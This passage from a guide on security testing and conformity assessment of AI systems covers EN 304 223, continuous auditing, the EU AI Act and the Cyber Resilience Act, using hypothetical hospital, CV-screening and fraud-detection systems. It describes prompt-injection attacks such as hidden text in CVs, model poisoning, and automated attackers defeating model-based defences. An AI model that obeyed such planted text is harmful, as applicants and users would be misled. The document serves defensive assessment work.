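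For some systems, no test result will be good enough. The NCSC, quoted in ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks*, says a system that cannot tolerate the remaining risk "may not be a good use case for LLMs". A hospital that wanted its chatbot to change prescriptions without a pharmacist's approval would probably be in that position. It can learn this from the threat model, before it pays for security testing.

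### Testing limits instead of behaviour

Many security specialists conclude that organisations should rely less on how a model behaves and more on the limits the surrounding system places on it. Dziemian and colleagues call for designs that restrict what an AI agent can do and keep untrusted text out of decisions about its next step.

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (April 2026) tested nine defensive set-ups for models that had been given secrets to keep. A program that learned from each response attacked the set-ups more than 20,000 times. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The one that held used ordinary program code to check each answer before the user saw it, and it let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks.

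Gemini 4 Argon also withstood 15,000 attempts, until a stronger attacker succeeded. The check in program code withstood the same number, but it offers a second kind of evidence. An assessor can read the rule, send it forbidden answers directly and see whether it blocks them, without first persuading the model. The shop's tester could try every forbidden function of the order system in the same way, but nobody can list every text that might persuade a model.

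Program code can have mistakes, and a limit covers only the things on its list, as the indirect route to Cline's release process showed. Actions that are harmless alone can also do damage in combination. Kurakin and colleagues give the example of listing the files in a folder, encrypting them and deleting the originals. Each step is routine work for an administrator, but together they are a ransomware attack. Testers therefore have to try combinations of permitted actions, which greatly increases the number of tests.

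Limits on an AI system also make it less useful. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported NCSC's comments on one proposed safeguard, which its author admitted would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". A shop loses little if its chatbot cannot issue refunds, but a company that wants an agent to read its e-mail, update its accounts and pay its suppliers would lose most of the reason for buying one.

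In some systems, the attacker's goal is to manipulate an action the system is allowed to take. The secrets in the April experiment were fixed pieces of text that a program could look for, but no simple program can recognise misleading health advice. The CV assistant needs only permission to give a rating, and a manipulated rating is what the attacker wants. The maker cannot remove that permission, so it has to test the model's behaviour with the strongest attackers it can afford. The employer can still limit the effect of a manipulated rating by having a recruiter read the CV before rejecting or inviting anyone.

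## How does the evidence stay valid when the system changes?

Suppose the supplier of the hospital's chatbot replaces the underlying model in July, and the hospital rewrites the system prompt in August. The May security test report is still accurate about version 1.4, but patients are now using a different version.

The hospital does not have to repeat every test when the system changes, because each result depends on only some of its parts. The permission tests from May remain valid if the model is replaced, because the booking system applies the same rules to requests from any model. The result on planted health advice would no longer be valid, because it depended on how the old model responded to the text. The hospital can list beside each record the components it depends on, and treat the record as out of date when one of them changes.

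| Change | What to repeat | What still holds | How the hospital finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| New model version | Attack tests on the model; the 100 fixed questions | Permission tests | The supplier's notice |
| Changed system prompt | Attack tests on the model; the 100 fixed questions | Permission tests; supplier assessment | Version history |
| New public website as a source | Threat model; tests with planted text | Permission tests | Log of documents |
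| New tool, such as sending text messages | Threat model; permission tests; tests of combined actions | Checks on the leaflets | The developers' request for a new permission |
| Silent update by the supplier | All tests of the model's behaviour | Permission tests | Changed answers to the nightly questions, if it notices at all |
| Newly discovered attack | Tests that use the new attack | Records of what the system is and who can access it | Security bulletins and reports from outsiders |

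The last row is easy to overlook because it applies when nothing in the hospital has changed. Google DeepMind's researchers beat a model that had withstood 15,000 attacks by using stronger AI agents as attackers. A hospital that reviewed its evidence only after its own updates would miss a result like this.

### What the standard requires after a change

Under provision 5.4.1-2 of EN 304 223, Developers *should* treat a major update as a new version of the model and test its security again. ETSI does not define "major". Examples in ETSI's guide include running automated tests of a chatbot's guardrails after switching to a new major version of the model, and testing a fraud detector with disguised payments after a major retraining.

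Some duties after a change are binding. New or changed settings require a new review of the threats (5.1.3-1.1), and Developers must repeat their data checks when they revise a model in response to user feedback. Developers and System Operators must also re-run evaluations on released models that they intend to use (5.2.3-3), which seems to include new versions of models they already use. An assessor could add that 5.2.5-1 requires tests of *all* models and systems that Developers release. On that reading, Developers must test every update before releasing it, and the recommendation concerns only how thorough the new tests are.

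The hospital could count any new model, data source, connection or wider permission as a major change. For a small edit to the prompt, it would run the 100 questions and repeat a few hundred old attacks. Ten small edits can change a chatbot as much as one large one, so the hospital could also count every tenth small edit as major.

The age of evidence alone is a poor way to judge whether it is still valid, although ETSI lets "regularly" mean once a year where the risk is lower. If the supplier releases a new model every two months and the hospital tests once a year, the results apply to the current model for only two months of the year. ETSI recommends that Developers give operators preview access to new versions, for example through a quarterly trial programme. The hospital could then finish its tests before patients use the new model.

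### Continuous auditing, step by step

An organisation with many components and frequent releases will struggle to keep track of all this by hand. ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (TS 104 008, 2026) describes how to use software to repeat much of the assessment. It covers all kinds of requirements, including security, accuracy, fairness and privacy. Neither TS 104 008 nor EN 304 223 lists the other in its references, so an organisation has to work out for itself how to use them together.

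The organisation first gathers its requirements from laws, standards, contracts and internal policies into one document, the "Conformity Specification". Where requirements conflict, legal obligations come first, then harmonised standards, then industry practice and internal policies. The fraud company's document could combine the provisions of EN 304 223 with the security terms in its bank contracts.

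The next step, which ETSI calls operationalization, turns each requirement into something a program can measure. The organisation identifies the risk behind the requirement, chooses a metric and a threshold, and decides how and how often to measure. It must justify the threshold based on the system's intended use and record known sources of uncertainty, such as a model that gives different answers to the same question. The results go into a machine-readable file, which also configures the assessment programs. The people who rely on the assessment review and approve this file at the start and after significant changes.

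ETSI's example is an assistant that summarises customers' support requests and drafts replies. Its answers and logs must contain no readable personal data. The metric is the share of outputs and log entries in which a scanner detects such data, and the threshold is 0.5%. The company runs the scan every week and whenever it deploys a new version, and keeps the evidence for 180 days.

After this preparation, the assessment runs in cycles, which start on a schedule or after an event such as an update, data drift or a security anomaly. Programs collect logs, settings and test results, calculate the metrics and compare them with the thresholds. They then produce a report with a status, which in ETSI's scheme is compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant. If a metric fails, the organisation corrects the problem, and the next cycle shows whether the correction worked.

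Each result is a record with fixed fields, such as the system's version, the period, the measured value, the threshold and a link to the evidence, so another organisation's program can read it. This could help the hospital, which depends on its supplier for much of its evidence. ETSI's method lets the hospital's program query the supplier's latest results and include them in its own assessment. But the supplier would have to offer an interface for these queries, and the hospital would receive a verdict on the model that it could not check.

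The provider can use the same report for a self-assessment or an outside assessment. In a self-assessment, the provider reviews the report and records the status itself. In an outside assessment, the provider gives the auditor the report and the evidence, possibly through an API that updates the auditor's own system. The auditor should also examine the metrics and thresholds, because a program will apply a threshold even if it was badly chosen.

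### One cycle for one metric

The fraud company wants to be sure its servers run only approved models. Provision 5.2.1-2 requires it to track and authenticate its assets, and the risk is that a server runs a model that somebody has altered or the company has withdrawn. The metric is the share of model copies in use whose hash is on the company's approved list.

The company sets the threshold at 100% because one wrong copy could let a fraud through and comparing hashes produces practically no false alarms. The check runs every night, after each release and whenever a server starts accepting payments. On 13 October, server 17, one of the 25, returns from a long repair.

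| Time | Event | Copies that match | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:00 | Scheduled check, with server 17 still away | 24 of 24 (100%) | Compliant |
| 14:10 | Server 17 starts accepting payments, which triggers a check | 24 of 25 (96%) | Non-compliant |
| 14:25 | An engineer takes server 17 out of service | 24 of 24 (100%) | Partially compliant, because the cause remains |
| 16:30 | The engineer installs the approved version and changes the start-up program so that servers refuse any other | No check | Partially compliant |
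| 16:35 | Server 17 returns, which triggers another check | 25 of 25 (100%) | Compliant |

The company finds the unknown hash in its model register. It matches version 4.0, which was on the server when that machine went for repair in June. ETSI does not define "partially compliant", so the company had to decide that the term covers a withdrawn server with an unexplained fault.

The status returns to green at 16:35, but the company still has to recheck the 900 payments that server 17 screened in those 15 minutes, using a model last trained on fraud data in February. It runs them through the current version, which flags two that the old one did not, and tells the banks.

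The program should count the copies using the network's list of machines that are answering payment requests. If it had counted only machines with the checking program installed, and server 17 lacked that program, it would have reported 24 of 24 all afternoon. The count excludes the two banks that run the model themselves, so either the report should state this or the banks should run the same check and send in their results.

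Even an accurate result of 100% shows only that the servers run the files on the list. If an intruder added a poisoned model's hash to the list, the model would pass every check. The company therefore requires two people to approve each change to the list.

### What programs cannot measure

Hashes suit this method unusually well. Under TS 104 008, an organisation should be able to derive metrics from a source of requirements and audit it continuously. Much of EN 304 223 does not fit that description. Knoblauch, one of the method's developers at the research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, concedes in the presentation *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment* that some things that matter for quality cannot be measured.

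| Provision | What a program can check | What needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| 5.1.1-1.1, training for each role | Each developer has a training record less than a year old | Whether developers recognise an attack on their own system |
| 5.1.2-1, assessment before creating a system | The assessment is older than the first code | Whether management took the risks seriously |
| 5.1.2-7, due diligence on providers | The assessment is on file and the contract has not expired | Whether the terms are good enough and the provider keeps to them |
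| 5.1.4-3, human oversight as a control | Analysts' scores on payments with known answers | Whether analysts have the time and authority to overrule the detector |

The checks in the middle column are still useful because they show when a record is too old and can prompt someone to look at it. However, a reader may wrongly take "compliant" to cover the whole standard. A status report could prevent this by stating, for example, that programs checked 30 provisions last night and that a person last checked the other 42 in May.

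AI may move some of the work from the last column to the middle one. ETSI's working group on AI testing plans to use AI to generate conformance tests, run them and report the results. A language model could already check a supplier's contract for a clause on notice of model changes, but it could not tell from the contract whether the supplier gives that notice. TS 104 008 requires organisations to account for any AI in their testing tools when they assess uncertainty, which is sensible because attackers can easily fool a model that acts as a judge.

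### Thresholds chosen to be passed

A company that sets its own thresholds can choose ones it already meets. ETSI's example of the support assistant shows how this could happen without bad intent. The requirement allows no personal data at all, but the threshold allows 0.5%, partly because scanners raise false alarms. The scanner flags 0.3%, and the result is reported as "conformant". If the assistant produced 20,000 outputs and log entries that month, the scanner flagged 60 of them. Some would be false alarms, but someone has to read them to find out how many.

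Another weakness of the metric is that a worse scanner gives a better result. If the company switched to a scanner that missed half of the names, the measured share would fall. The company should regularly put invented names and addresses into a test copy of the logs and require the scanner to find nearly all of them.

ETSI's main safeguard is that the organisation has to document and justify each threshold so that others can challenge it, which helps only if someone does. An outside auditor has to verify or accept the organisation's choices "where applicable", but in a self-assessment the organisation reviews them itself.

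Accepted risks are a wider loophole, because under TS 104 008 a risk that the organisation accepts is no longer part of the assessment. The fraud company could accept the risk that rivals copy its model, drop the metric for it and remain compliant. The specification requires a named owner with authority to accept risks, and the company has to record that ownership with the status. An assessor should also ask for the list of accepted risks, because the status does not show what the company left out.

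The organisation under assessment also runs the programs that collect the evidence, so a dishonest engineer could feed them false data. An earlier version of the method, which Knoblauch proposed for certification, included tamper-proof data collection and a separation of duties. TS 104 008 calls for integrity checks and traceable records, but the provider still collects the evidence. A bank that relies on the results could compare a few reports with the original logs.

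### Speed and its limits

Many metrics are measured too rarely to detect non-conformities "in real time", as ETSI promises the method will help to do. They also can't support the "continuously valid declaration of conformity" that *Automating Lifecycle Compliance* (Knoblauch and Großmann, 2026) describes. If the support assistant begins to leak addresses an hour after its weekly scan, the company will keep reporting that it conforms for almost seven days. Each status should therefore show the times of the last and next measurements.

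Detecting drift quickly can also lead to retraining too soon. In ETSI's other example, a program compares the data that a sales forecasting model receives with its training data. The drift measure is 0.27, above the limit of 0.20, and the report lists a plan to retrain the model on recent data within eight days. That is reasonable for sales figures, which usually change because customers do. For a fraud detector, the drift could come from an attack, so a program can raise the alarm, but a person should find the cause before anyone retrains the model.

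There is still little evidence that the method works in practice. *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI Systems* (2025) reports a trial on one system, which answers questions about medical images. The researchers took requirements from part of a questionnaire on AI in medical devices and turned them into measurements. A trial this small can show that this step is possible, but not how well the method would work on a fraud detector under attack, or whether it would find more faults than a good yearly audit.

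The method may also take more work than a small organisation can manage. ETSI requires staff who can turn legal and technical requirements into metrics, and infrastructure for continuous monitoring. The garden furniture shop has one chatbot and one web developer. It can write the triggers into the "next review" column of its table and have the developer repeat the 50 attempts to read other customers' orders after every update of the order system.

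## Does meeting a standard satisfy the law?

The garden furniture shop can largely decide how much of this work to do. EN 304 223 is voluntary, and the security rules in the EU's AI Act do not cover a chatbot that looks up orders. The maker of the CV-screening assistant has less choice, because the Act classifies software that filters job applications as high-risk, and Article 15 sets security requirements for high-risk systems. Meeting every provision of EN 304 223 would give the maker useful evidence, but the authorities would not have to accept it as proof of compliance.

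### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a high-risk system's life. Its fifth paragraph requires the system to resist outsiders who exploit its vulnerabilities to change its use, outputs or performance. The protective measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. Where appropriate, they must include ways to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with a ready-made component, such as a downloaded model), inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

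Like EN 304 223, the article contains no figures, but it is stricter in some places. ETSI only recommends log analysis, while the Act explicitly names detection, and the maker of the CV assistant would need a good reason to leave detection out.

The duty falls on the "provider", the party that develops a system, or has it developed, and sells it or puts it into service under its own name. An employer that buys the CV assistant is a "deployer" and has lighter duties, such as following the instructions for use. The table shows how the Act applies to the systems from earlier sections.

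| System | High-risk? | Article 15 applies from |
|---|---|---|
| CV-screening assistant | Yes, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III) | 2 December 2027 |
| Fraud detector | No, because the entry on creditworthiness makes an exception for detecting financial fraud | Does not apply |
| Shop's chatbot | No | Does not apply |
| Hospital's chatbot for appointments and general advice | Probably not | Does not apply |
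| The same chatbot, if it sorted emergency patients by urgency | Yes, because emergency triage is on the list | 2 December 2027 |
| Software in a medical device that needs an outside assessment | Yes, as part of a regulated product | 2 August 2028 |

Other laws still apply to the systems that are not high-risk. The EU's data protection regulation, for example, requires the hospital to protect its patients' data whatever software it uses.

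The Act also gives the maker of the CV assistant a stronger position with its model supplier. EN 304 223 lets a supplier keep its design documentation private, but Article 25 of the Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help the provider needs to comply. The 2026 amendment lets authorities impose fines for breaking this rule.

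### The dates in the Official Journal

The rules for high-risk AI systems were originally due to start applying on 2 August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, signed on 8 July 2026, postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, which are mostly stand-alone systems. For AI that is a regulated product, such as a medical device, toy or lift, or a safety component of one, they apply from 2 August 2028. The regulation treats machinery separately, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

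The recitals, which explain a regulation's purpose, give late standards and late national authorities as reasons for the delay. But the new dates are fixed, as Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out, so the duties will begin on 2 December 2027 even if the security standard isn't ready.

Systems already on the market get a longer transition. If the maker sells its CV assistant before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, unless the design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

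This exemption could discourage makers from improving their products. Installing a filter against hidden text would probably not count as a significant change, but replacing the underlying model with a more resistant one might. A maker could put off the replacement to keep its exemption, leaving its customers with the weaker model.

### How a standard creates a presumption

After European standards bodies publish a standard that the European Commission requested, the Commission checks whether it accurately reflects the law, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. If it does, the Commission cites the standard in the Official Journal. Authorities then presume that a system conforming to the standard meets the legal requirements the standard covers. A regulator accepts such a product as lawful "unless someone shows otherwise", according to Help Net Security's *17 draft Cyber Resilience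 Act standards are open for comment* (2026).

Harmonised standards are voluntary. A provider that follows one can cite it as evidence of compliance, and it is then up to the inspector to find a fault. Otherwise, the provider has to show in its technical documentation how its own measures satisfy Article 15, and an inspector can question every step.

Suppose an inspector adds hidden text to 50 CVs and the assistant then rates 30 of them higher. The maker may have followed the whole standard, but the inspector now has evidence that the system is not resilient, which might rebut the presumption of conformity. Under Article 82, authorities must also require corrective measures for a system that fully complies with the Act if it still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

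A presumption covers only the subject of the standard. The first harmonised standard for the AI Act is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. According to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), it gives providers a presumption for Article 17, on quality management systems. It does not give the maker of the CV assistant a presumption about data poisoning or prompt injection.

Some EU product laws let manufacturers assess their own products if they have applied harmonised standards. Under the amended AI Act, a manufacturer whose product contains high-risk AI can use this option only if it also applies harmonised standards, or specifications that the Commission has adopted in their place, for all the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. While the security standard is missing, manufacturers cannot meet this condition with standards alone.

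### The draft written for Article 15(5)

The missing security standard is prEN 18282 ("pr" marks a draft). CEN and its sister organisation for electrical engineering, CENELEC, are writing it in a joint committee. The standard is meant to support the security requirements in Article 15(5), according to CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026).

The draft's clauses follow roughly the same sequence as the earlier sections on tasks and threat models. The provider determines the relevant circumstances, including the assets and how people will use the system. It then identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks, selects measures, tests them and documents the results. The clause on measures has separate headings for preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling each of the five problems in Article 15(5), 25 in all.

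Several other headings in the draft fill gaps in EN 304 223, including clauses on the life cycle events that trigger testing, assumptions about the attacker's knowledge, and acceptance criteria. A binding annex lists AI-specific assets, a term that ETSI left undefined. The draft also defines direct and indirect prompt injection, which ETSI mentions only in its introduction. But the clause on threats to generative AI, where prompt injection presumably belongs, is only about a page long.

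The draft's introduction sets out four principles for reading it, and the third covers techniques that are immature or unavailable for some systems. If a technique is "not reasonably attainable", the provider can use an alternative measure, provided it can justify that measure in the technical documentation. For example, the maker of the CV assistant has no reliable way to stop its model from following hidden text, so it could instead compare the extracted text with the visible page. It would explain in its documentation which techniques it had tried and why they failed.

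This rule is more demanding than ETSI's test method for consumer devices, where a laboratory only checks that a justification for skipping a recommendation exists. Technical documentation under the AI Act has to demonstrate compliance, so an authority can reject a poor reason. It is less clear how much the presumption would help a provider that relied on many of the alternatives the standard would permit, because the authority would have to judge each one on its merits, much as it would without a standard.

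The draft covers only security problems specific to AI, though CEN and CENELEC state that conventional security requirements still apply. Article 15(5) covers both, because somebody who logs in with a stolen password and changes the assistant's settings also alters its outputs. The maker will therefore need other evidence for its accounts, servers and software updates. EN 304 223 covers both AI-specific and conventional security, so it is useful alongside the draft.

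### When the draft could take effect

CEN and CENELEC submitted the draft for public enquiry on 7 May 2026, more than eight months after the due date in their catalogue record, *prEN 18282*. DIN, the German national standards body, took comments from 15 May to 15 July, according to its *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The catalogue record gives 12 January 2027 as the publication date and lists the draft as not harmonised. The European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), last updated on 21 October 2026, lists the quality management standard as the only harmonised one and the rest as still in development. In early December, Arthur Cox still reported it as the first.

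If CEN and CENELEC keep to their January 2027 date, the Commission will have almost eleven months for its review before 2 December 2027. This seems feasible, since the quality management standard was about to enter its enquiry in late October 2025 and became a harmonised standard about a year later. At that pace, the security standard would reach the Official Journal around May 2027. However, the standards bodies missed deadlines for the whole set of standards in April and August 2025.

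CEN and CENELEC (2025) introduced a temporary fast track for AI standards. If a draft gets a positive result at enquiry, they can skip the formal vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. If prEN 18282 takes this route, a mistake that a company pointed out in June 2026 could remain in the published standard until it is revised.

Outsiders also find it hard to see how the committees reach their decisions. In November 2026, European Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make the process more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Her request matters because a harmonised standard has legal effects that an ordinary one does not.

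### What EN 304 223 is worth under the Act

Meeting EN 304 223 does not create a presumption of compliance with the AI Act. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI Act standards, while ETSI adopted EN 304 223 through the procedure for its members' own proposals. Buyers could wrongly assume that the presumption applies because EN 304 223 is called a "European Standard".

ETSI describes EN 304 223 as supporting the Act, which is true in the sense that the work overlaps. A maker that has a threat model, checks its training data and tests its system against attacks has done much of what Article 15(5) requires and has records to prove it. If no harmonised security standard exists on 2 December 2027, EN 304 223 will be one of the better sources a maker can use to argue that its measures were appropriate. The maker should still compare its file with the Act line by line, starting with the EN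 304 223 recommendations it skipped.

The company that supplies the maker's language model has its own duties under the Act, which apply to suppliers of general-purpose models. The Commission had not requested any standards for these suppliers by October 2026, and refers them to a code of practice instead. The Parliament's researchers note that only harmonised standards can provide a presumption of conformity.

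### The Cyber Resilience Act

A second EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/2847), covers hardware and software products that connect to a device or network. It applies to the fraud detection company's detector when the two banks run it on their own computers, because those banks receive a software product. The law generally doesn't cover a service that customers reach only through an API, unless the service supports a function of a product. For example, it would cover a cloud service that stores a connected camera's recordings.

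The Cyber Resilience Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for stand-alone high-risk systems. Its standards are somewhat further along than those for the AI Act. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* reports that the first, which sets out general principles for all products, came out on 18 November 2026 and that more than 30 are in preparation. ETSI has drafted 17 others for higher-risk products such as password managers, smart home assistants and connected toys. These are drafts, and even after they are cited in the Official Journal, manufacturers could choose another way to comply, although Poireault (2026), in *ETSI Proposes 17 Cybersecurity Standards to Support EU CRA*, describes them as standards that vendors will have to meet.

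If a high-risk AI system is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act, one assessment can count for both that law and the AI Act. Under Article 42 of the AI Act, as amended in 2026, a system that meets the conditions in the Cyber Resilience Act is deemed to comply with the security requirements of Article 15. Manufacturers still have to do the AI-specific work, because their declaration of conformity has to show that the product reaches the level of protection Article 15 requires. A general security standard that doesn't cover data poisoning would not be enough. The rule also doesn't apply to a CV assistant offered only as a web service outside the Cyber Resilience Act.

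Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, and severe incidents that affect a product's security, through a single EU platform. Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* sets out the deadlines. If the fraud company learns at 9:00 on a Monday that criminals are using a flaw in the software that the two banks installed, it must send an early warning by 9:00 on Tuesday and a fuller notification within 72 hours, by 9:00 on Thursday. The final report is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available or, for a severe incident, one month after the 72-hour notification.

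These deadlines are hard to apply to weaknesses in a model. If a gang finds a pattern of payments that the detector misses, the company may need weeks to tell whether the cause is an attack or drift, but the early warning is due within 24 hours of the company becoming aware. The company should decide in advance what evidence counts as awareness and who makes that decision at the weekend. It should also open reports from outsiders every day. ETSI's example policy of replying within 48 hours would be too slow if a report contained proof that criminals were already using the flaw.

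### Britain, the United States and Singapore

Outside the EU, the main frameworks for AI security are voluntary. Following the UK government's code, which was still awaiting a promised update in May 2026, creates no legal presumption of compliance. The code can still bind a company that accepts it in a contract, and a court deciding whether a company was negligent might consider its recommendations.

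In the United States, NIST released a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile (IR 8596) in December 2025 and invited comments until 30 January 2026. The profile applies NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, a list of outcomes that any organisation can aim for, to securing AI systems, using AI to defend against attacks, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these corresponds to the European standard, EN 304 223, so meeting every provision of that standard would not show that a company's staff could recognise, for example, a phone call with a cloned voice.

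NIST is also developing control overlays, which adapt its SP 800-53 control catalogue to particular uses of AI. Its August 2025 concept paper proposed overlays for generative AI assistants, predictive models, single AI agents, groups of agents, and AI developers. An overlay is more specific than a profile because it names the controls and explains how to adjust them. US federal agencies must choose their controls from SP 800-53, so overlays could affect them and their suppliers more directly than other organizations. Both projects were still at an early stage at the start of 2026, so a contract that refers to either should name the exact version.

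Singapore's Cyber Security Agency published its *Guidelines on Securing AI Systems* in October 2024, with a companion guide of practical measures. The guidelines cover five stages of an AI system's life cycle, similar to ETSI's phases, from planning to end of life. They address risk assessment, supply chains, monitoring and disposal. The agency consulted on an addendum about AI agents from October 2025 until the end of that year.

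### One file of evidence for several frameworks

A company that sells in several countries will want to collect its evidence once. To help with this, many consultants and standards bodies publish mappings, which are tables that match the requirements of one framework to those of another. Suppose the maker of the CV assistant sells it as software that employers install, so that both EU laws apply. The table starts from three files the maker built for EN 304 223 and shows what each file lacks for other frameworks.

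| File for EN 304 223 | EU AI Act | Cyber Resilience Act | NIST and Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy on reporting vulnerabilities, with dates of reports and replies (5.2.2-4) | Helps to show resilience, but the Act has no matching duty | Serves as the disclosure policy that manufacturers need; lacks the reports to authorities within 24 and 72 hours | Fits both almost unchanged |
| Logs of system and user actions (5.4.2-1) | Serves the duty to record events automatically; lacks proof that the maker keeps logs under its control for at least six months | Serves the duty to record security-related activity; lacks a way for users to opt out | Lacks proof that somebody monitors the logs |
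| Report on tests with hidden text in CVs (5.2.5-1) | Serves Article 15(5) for manipulated inputs; lacks tests for poisoning and the effect on applicants | Serves the duty to test regularly; lacks tests of the login, updates and other ordinary software | Serves the parts on testing; lacks proof that the maker improved the system afterwards |

The vulnerability file is the easiest to reuse across frameworks, because all those that address the subject call for a known address, somebody who reads the messages, and a timely response. But a mapping that only places 5.2.2-4 beside the corresponding duty in the Cyber Resilience Act would not show the Act's deadlines for notifying the authorities. A maker that had replied to every researcher on time could still break the law by missing those deadlines.

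Two requirements on the same subject can conflict, as they do for logging. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events throughout their lifetime. The Cyber Resilience Act requires products to record security-related activity but let users opt out. The maker could limit the opt-out to records that the AI Act does not require and document its reasoning. A table that lists both requirements only as "logging" would not show the conflict.

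The test report is the document most likely to mislead, because its acceptance criterion depends on whose risk the maker considered. The AI Act protects the fundamental rights of applicants, so an inspector might find a criterion based on the employer's risk tolerance too lenient. The attempts and results in the report would still be useful, but the maker would have to justify the criterion again.

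Mappings also tend to suggest that a match works in both directions. Logs kept for the AI Act's six-month minimum will satisfy ETSI EN 304 223, which sets no minimum, but a company that keeps its logs for 30 days could conform to the ETSI standard and fail the Act. Combining two tables makes the error worse. If one table matches the ETSI provision to an outcome in NIST's framework, and another matches that outcome to an EU law, evidence for the ETSI provision may not satisfy the law.

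The roles do not match exactly either. An employer that trains the CV assistant further on its own hiring records becomes a Developer in ETSI's terms. Under the AI Act, it becomes a provider only in certain cases, such as when it makes a substantial modification or sells the system under its own name. The original maker then has to give the new provider the technical documentation it needs, describe known limitations and failure modes, and allow access for testing. An employer that treats "Developer" and "provider" as equivalent could prepare for duties it does not have, or overlook documents it has a right to receive.

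The maker can avoid most of these errors by keeping one copy of each record and a separate row for each framework. Each row would give the exact requirement and its version, what the record proves, and what is still missing. The row for prEN 18282 would need a review once the final text is published, because the clauses and their numbers can still change.

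## Who checks the evidence, and how much does their approval show?

The maker of the CV-screening assistant can conform to EN 304 223 without anyone outside the company reading its files. Provision 5.2.5-2.1 only recommends that Developers and System Operators use independent security testers with skills relevant to their AI systems, so a company can do all its own testing and still conform. The AI Act also lets providers of recruitment software assess their own systems.

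ETSI requires only one outside check, the customer's due diligence on its suppliers (provision 5.1.2-7). It recommends but does not require that the customer ensure a supplier follows the standard.

### Four ways to check one product

Whether anyone finds the property-valuation company's old API address, the one without a daily limit, depends largely on who looks.

If the company declares its own conformity, the engineer tests the current address, sees that the limit works and honestly declares "Yes" for provision 5.2.2-2. The engineer has access to every server but has no reason to search for an address that everyone has forgotten.

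A customer, such as a chain of estate agents, might ask the company to fill in a questionnaire and share its latest test report. The customer is independent of the company, but it sees only what the company provides, and it worries more about its own clients' data than about rivals copying the model.

An independent tester with permission to scan the servers would probably find the old address within a day. But the company pays the tester and agrees on the scope, and a contract covering only "the valuation API" might exclude the old address.

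A government-appointed assessor would not be involved, since no law requires one for property valuations. In the EU, national authorities designate such assessors, called notified bodies, to examine certain regulated products, including some medical devices. The manufacturer pays for the assessment but has less power to narrow its scope, because it cannot sell the product without the notified body's approval.

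| Who checks | Cost to the company | Access | Independence | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company itself | A few days of staff time | Everything | None | Its own blind spots |
| A customer | Low per customer, but each one asks again | Documents, answers and its own account | High, but limited to its own interests | Anything the supplier leaves out |
| An independent auditor or tester | Fees, plus staff time to prepare | Whatever the contract allows | Good, though the company pays and can choose someone else | Anything outside the agreed scope |
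| A notified body | Usually the highest, with a wait before sale | What the law entitles it to see | Good, with public supervision | Changes made after the assessment |

An outside assessor can find faults even in a company that has checked itself carefully. Cyber Essentials, the UK government's certification scheme for basic security, has a self-assessed level and an audited one, called Plus. Pye Tait Consulting's *Cyber Essentials Scheme Impact Evaluation* (2024) reports that Marl International, a British maker of LED lighting, judged in its self-assessment that it already met about 90% of the requirements. When Marl moved up to Plus, the assessor found faults, which Marl then fixed.

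Suppliers also buy certificates to avoid answering the same questions repeatedly. Cafcass, a public body that advises English family courts, told the evaluators that a security questionnaire could take up to four hours. A supplier whose 40 customers each sent one a year could spend up to 160 hours answering them.

An assessor's access matters as much as its independence. DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes a range from "white box" access, in which the assessor can examine a system's inner workings, to access to documents only. Some methods fall in between, such as the one that TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, announced in October 2026 with its partner QuantPi. It measures a system's behaviour with statistical confidence limits and needs neither the model's parameters nor its training data. Such a test could show how often a fraud detector misses disguised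 payments, but the assessor would need the download log to find out whether the detector was trained on a poisoned copy of a public dataset.

### Certificates for organisations and for products

ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 are standards for management systems, the rules and routines by which an organisation runs part of its business. ISO/IEC 27001 covers information security, and ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers the development and use of AI. The auditor checks whether the organisation assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities, audits itself and corrects the faults it finds. The fraud company could hold both certificates and still sell version 4.3 of its detector, which it built on poisoned data. The certificates would make it more likely that the company had kept the records to trace the problem.

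Good management doesn't guarantee that basic controls are in place. Pye Tait Consulting's survey included 53 organisations with ISO/IEC 27001 certificates but no Cyber Essentials certificate. Of these, 42% (about 22) said they met only some of the Cyber Essentials controls, which include firewalls and prompt software updates. The group is small and the answers are self-reported.

Product schemes examine a particular system. The best-known scheme in ordinary security is Common Criteria, under which laboratories evaluate products at several levels of scrutiny. DSIT cites a 2021 survey in which certification took six months to a year on average, and many firms opted out because of the cost. That pace is slow for AI systems, whose models can change several times a year.

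### Reading the scope of a certificate

If the supplier of the hospital's chatbot model sends an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate, the hospital should check its scope first, because the supplier chooses which of its activities the certificate covers.

| Part of the certificate | Entry | What the hospital should notice |
|---|---|---|
| Activities | "Software development and customer support" | Running the model, which processes patients' messages, is missing |
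| Sites | Leeds | The messages go to a data centre in Frankfurt |
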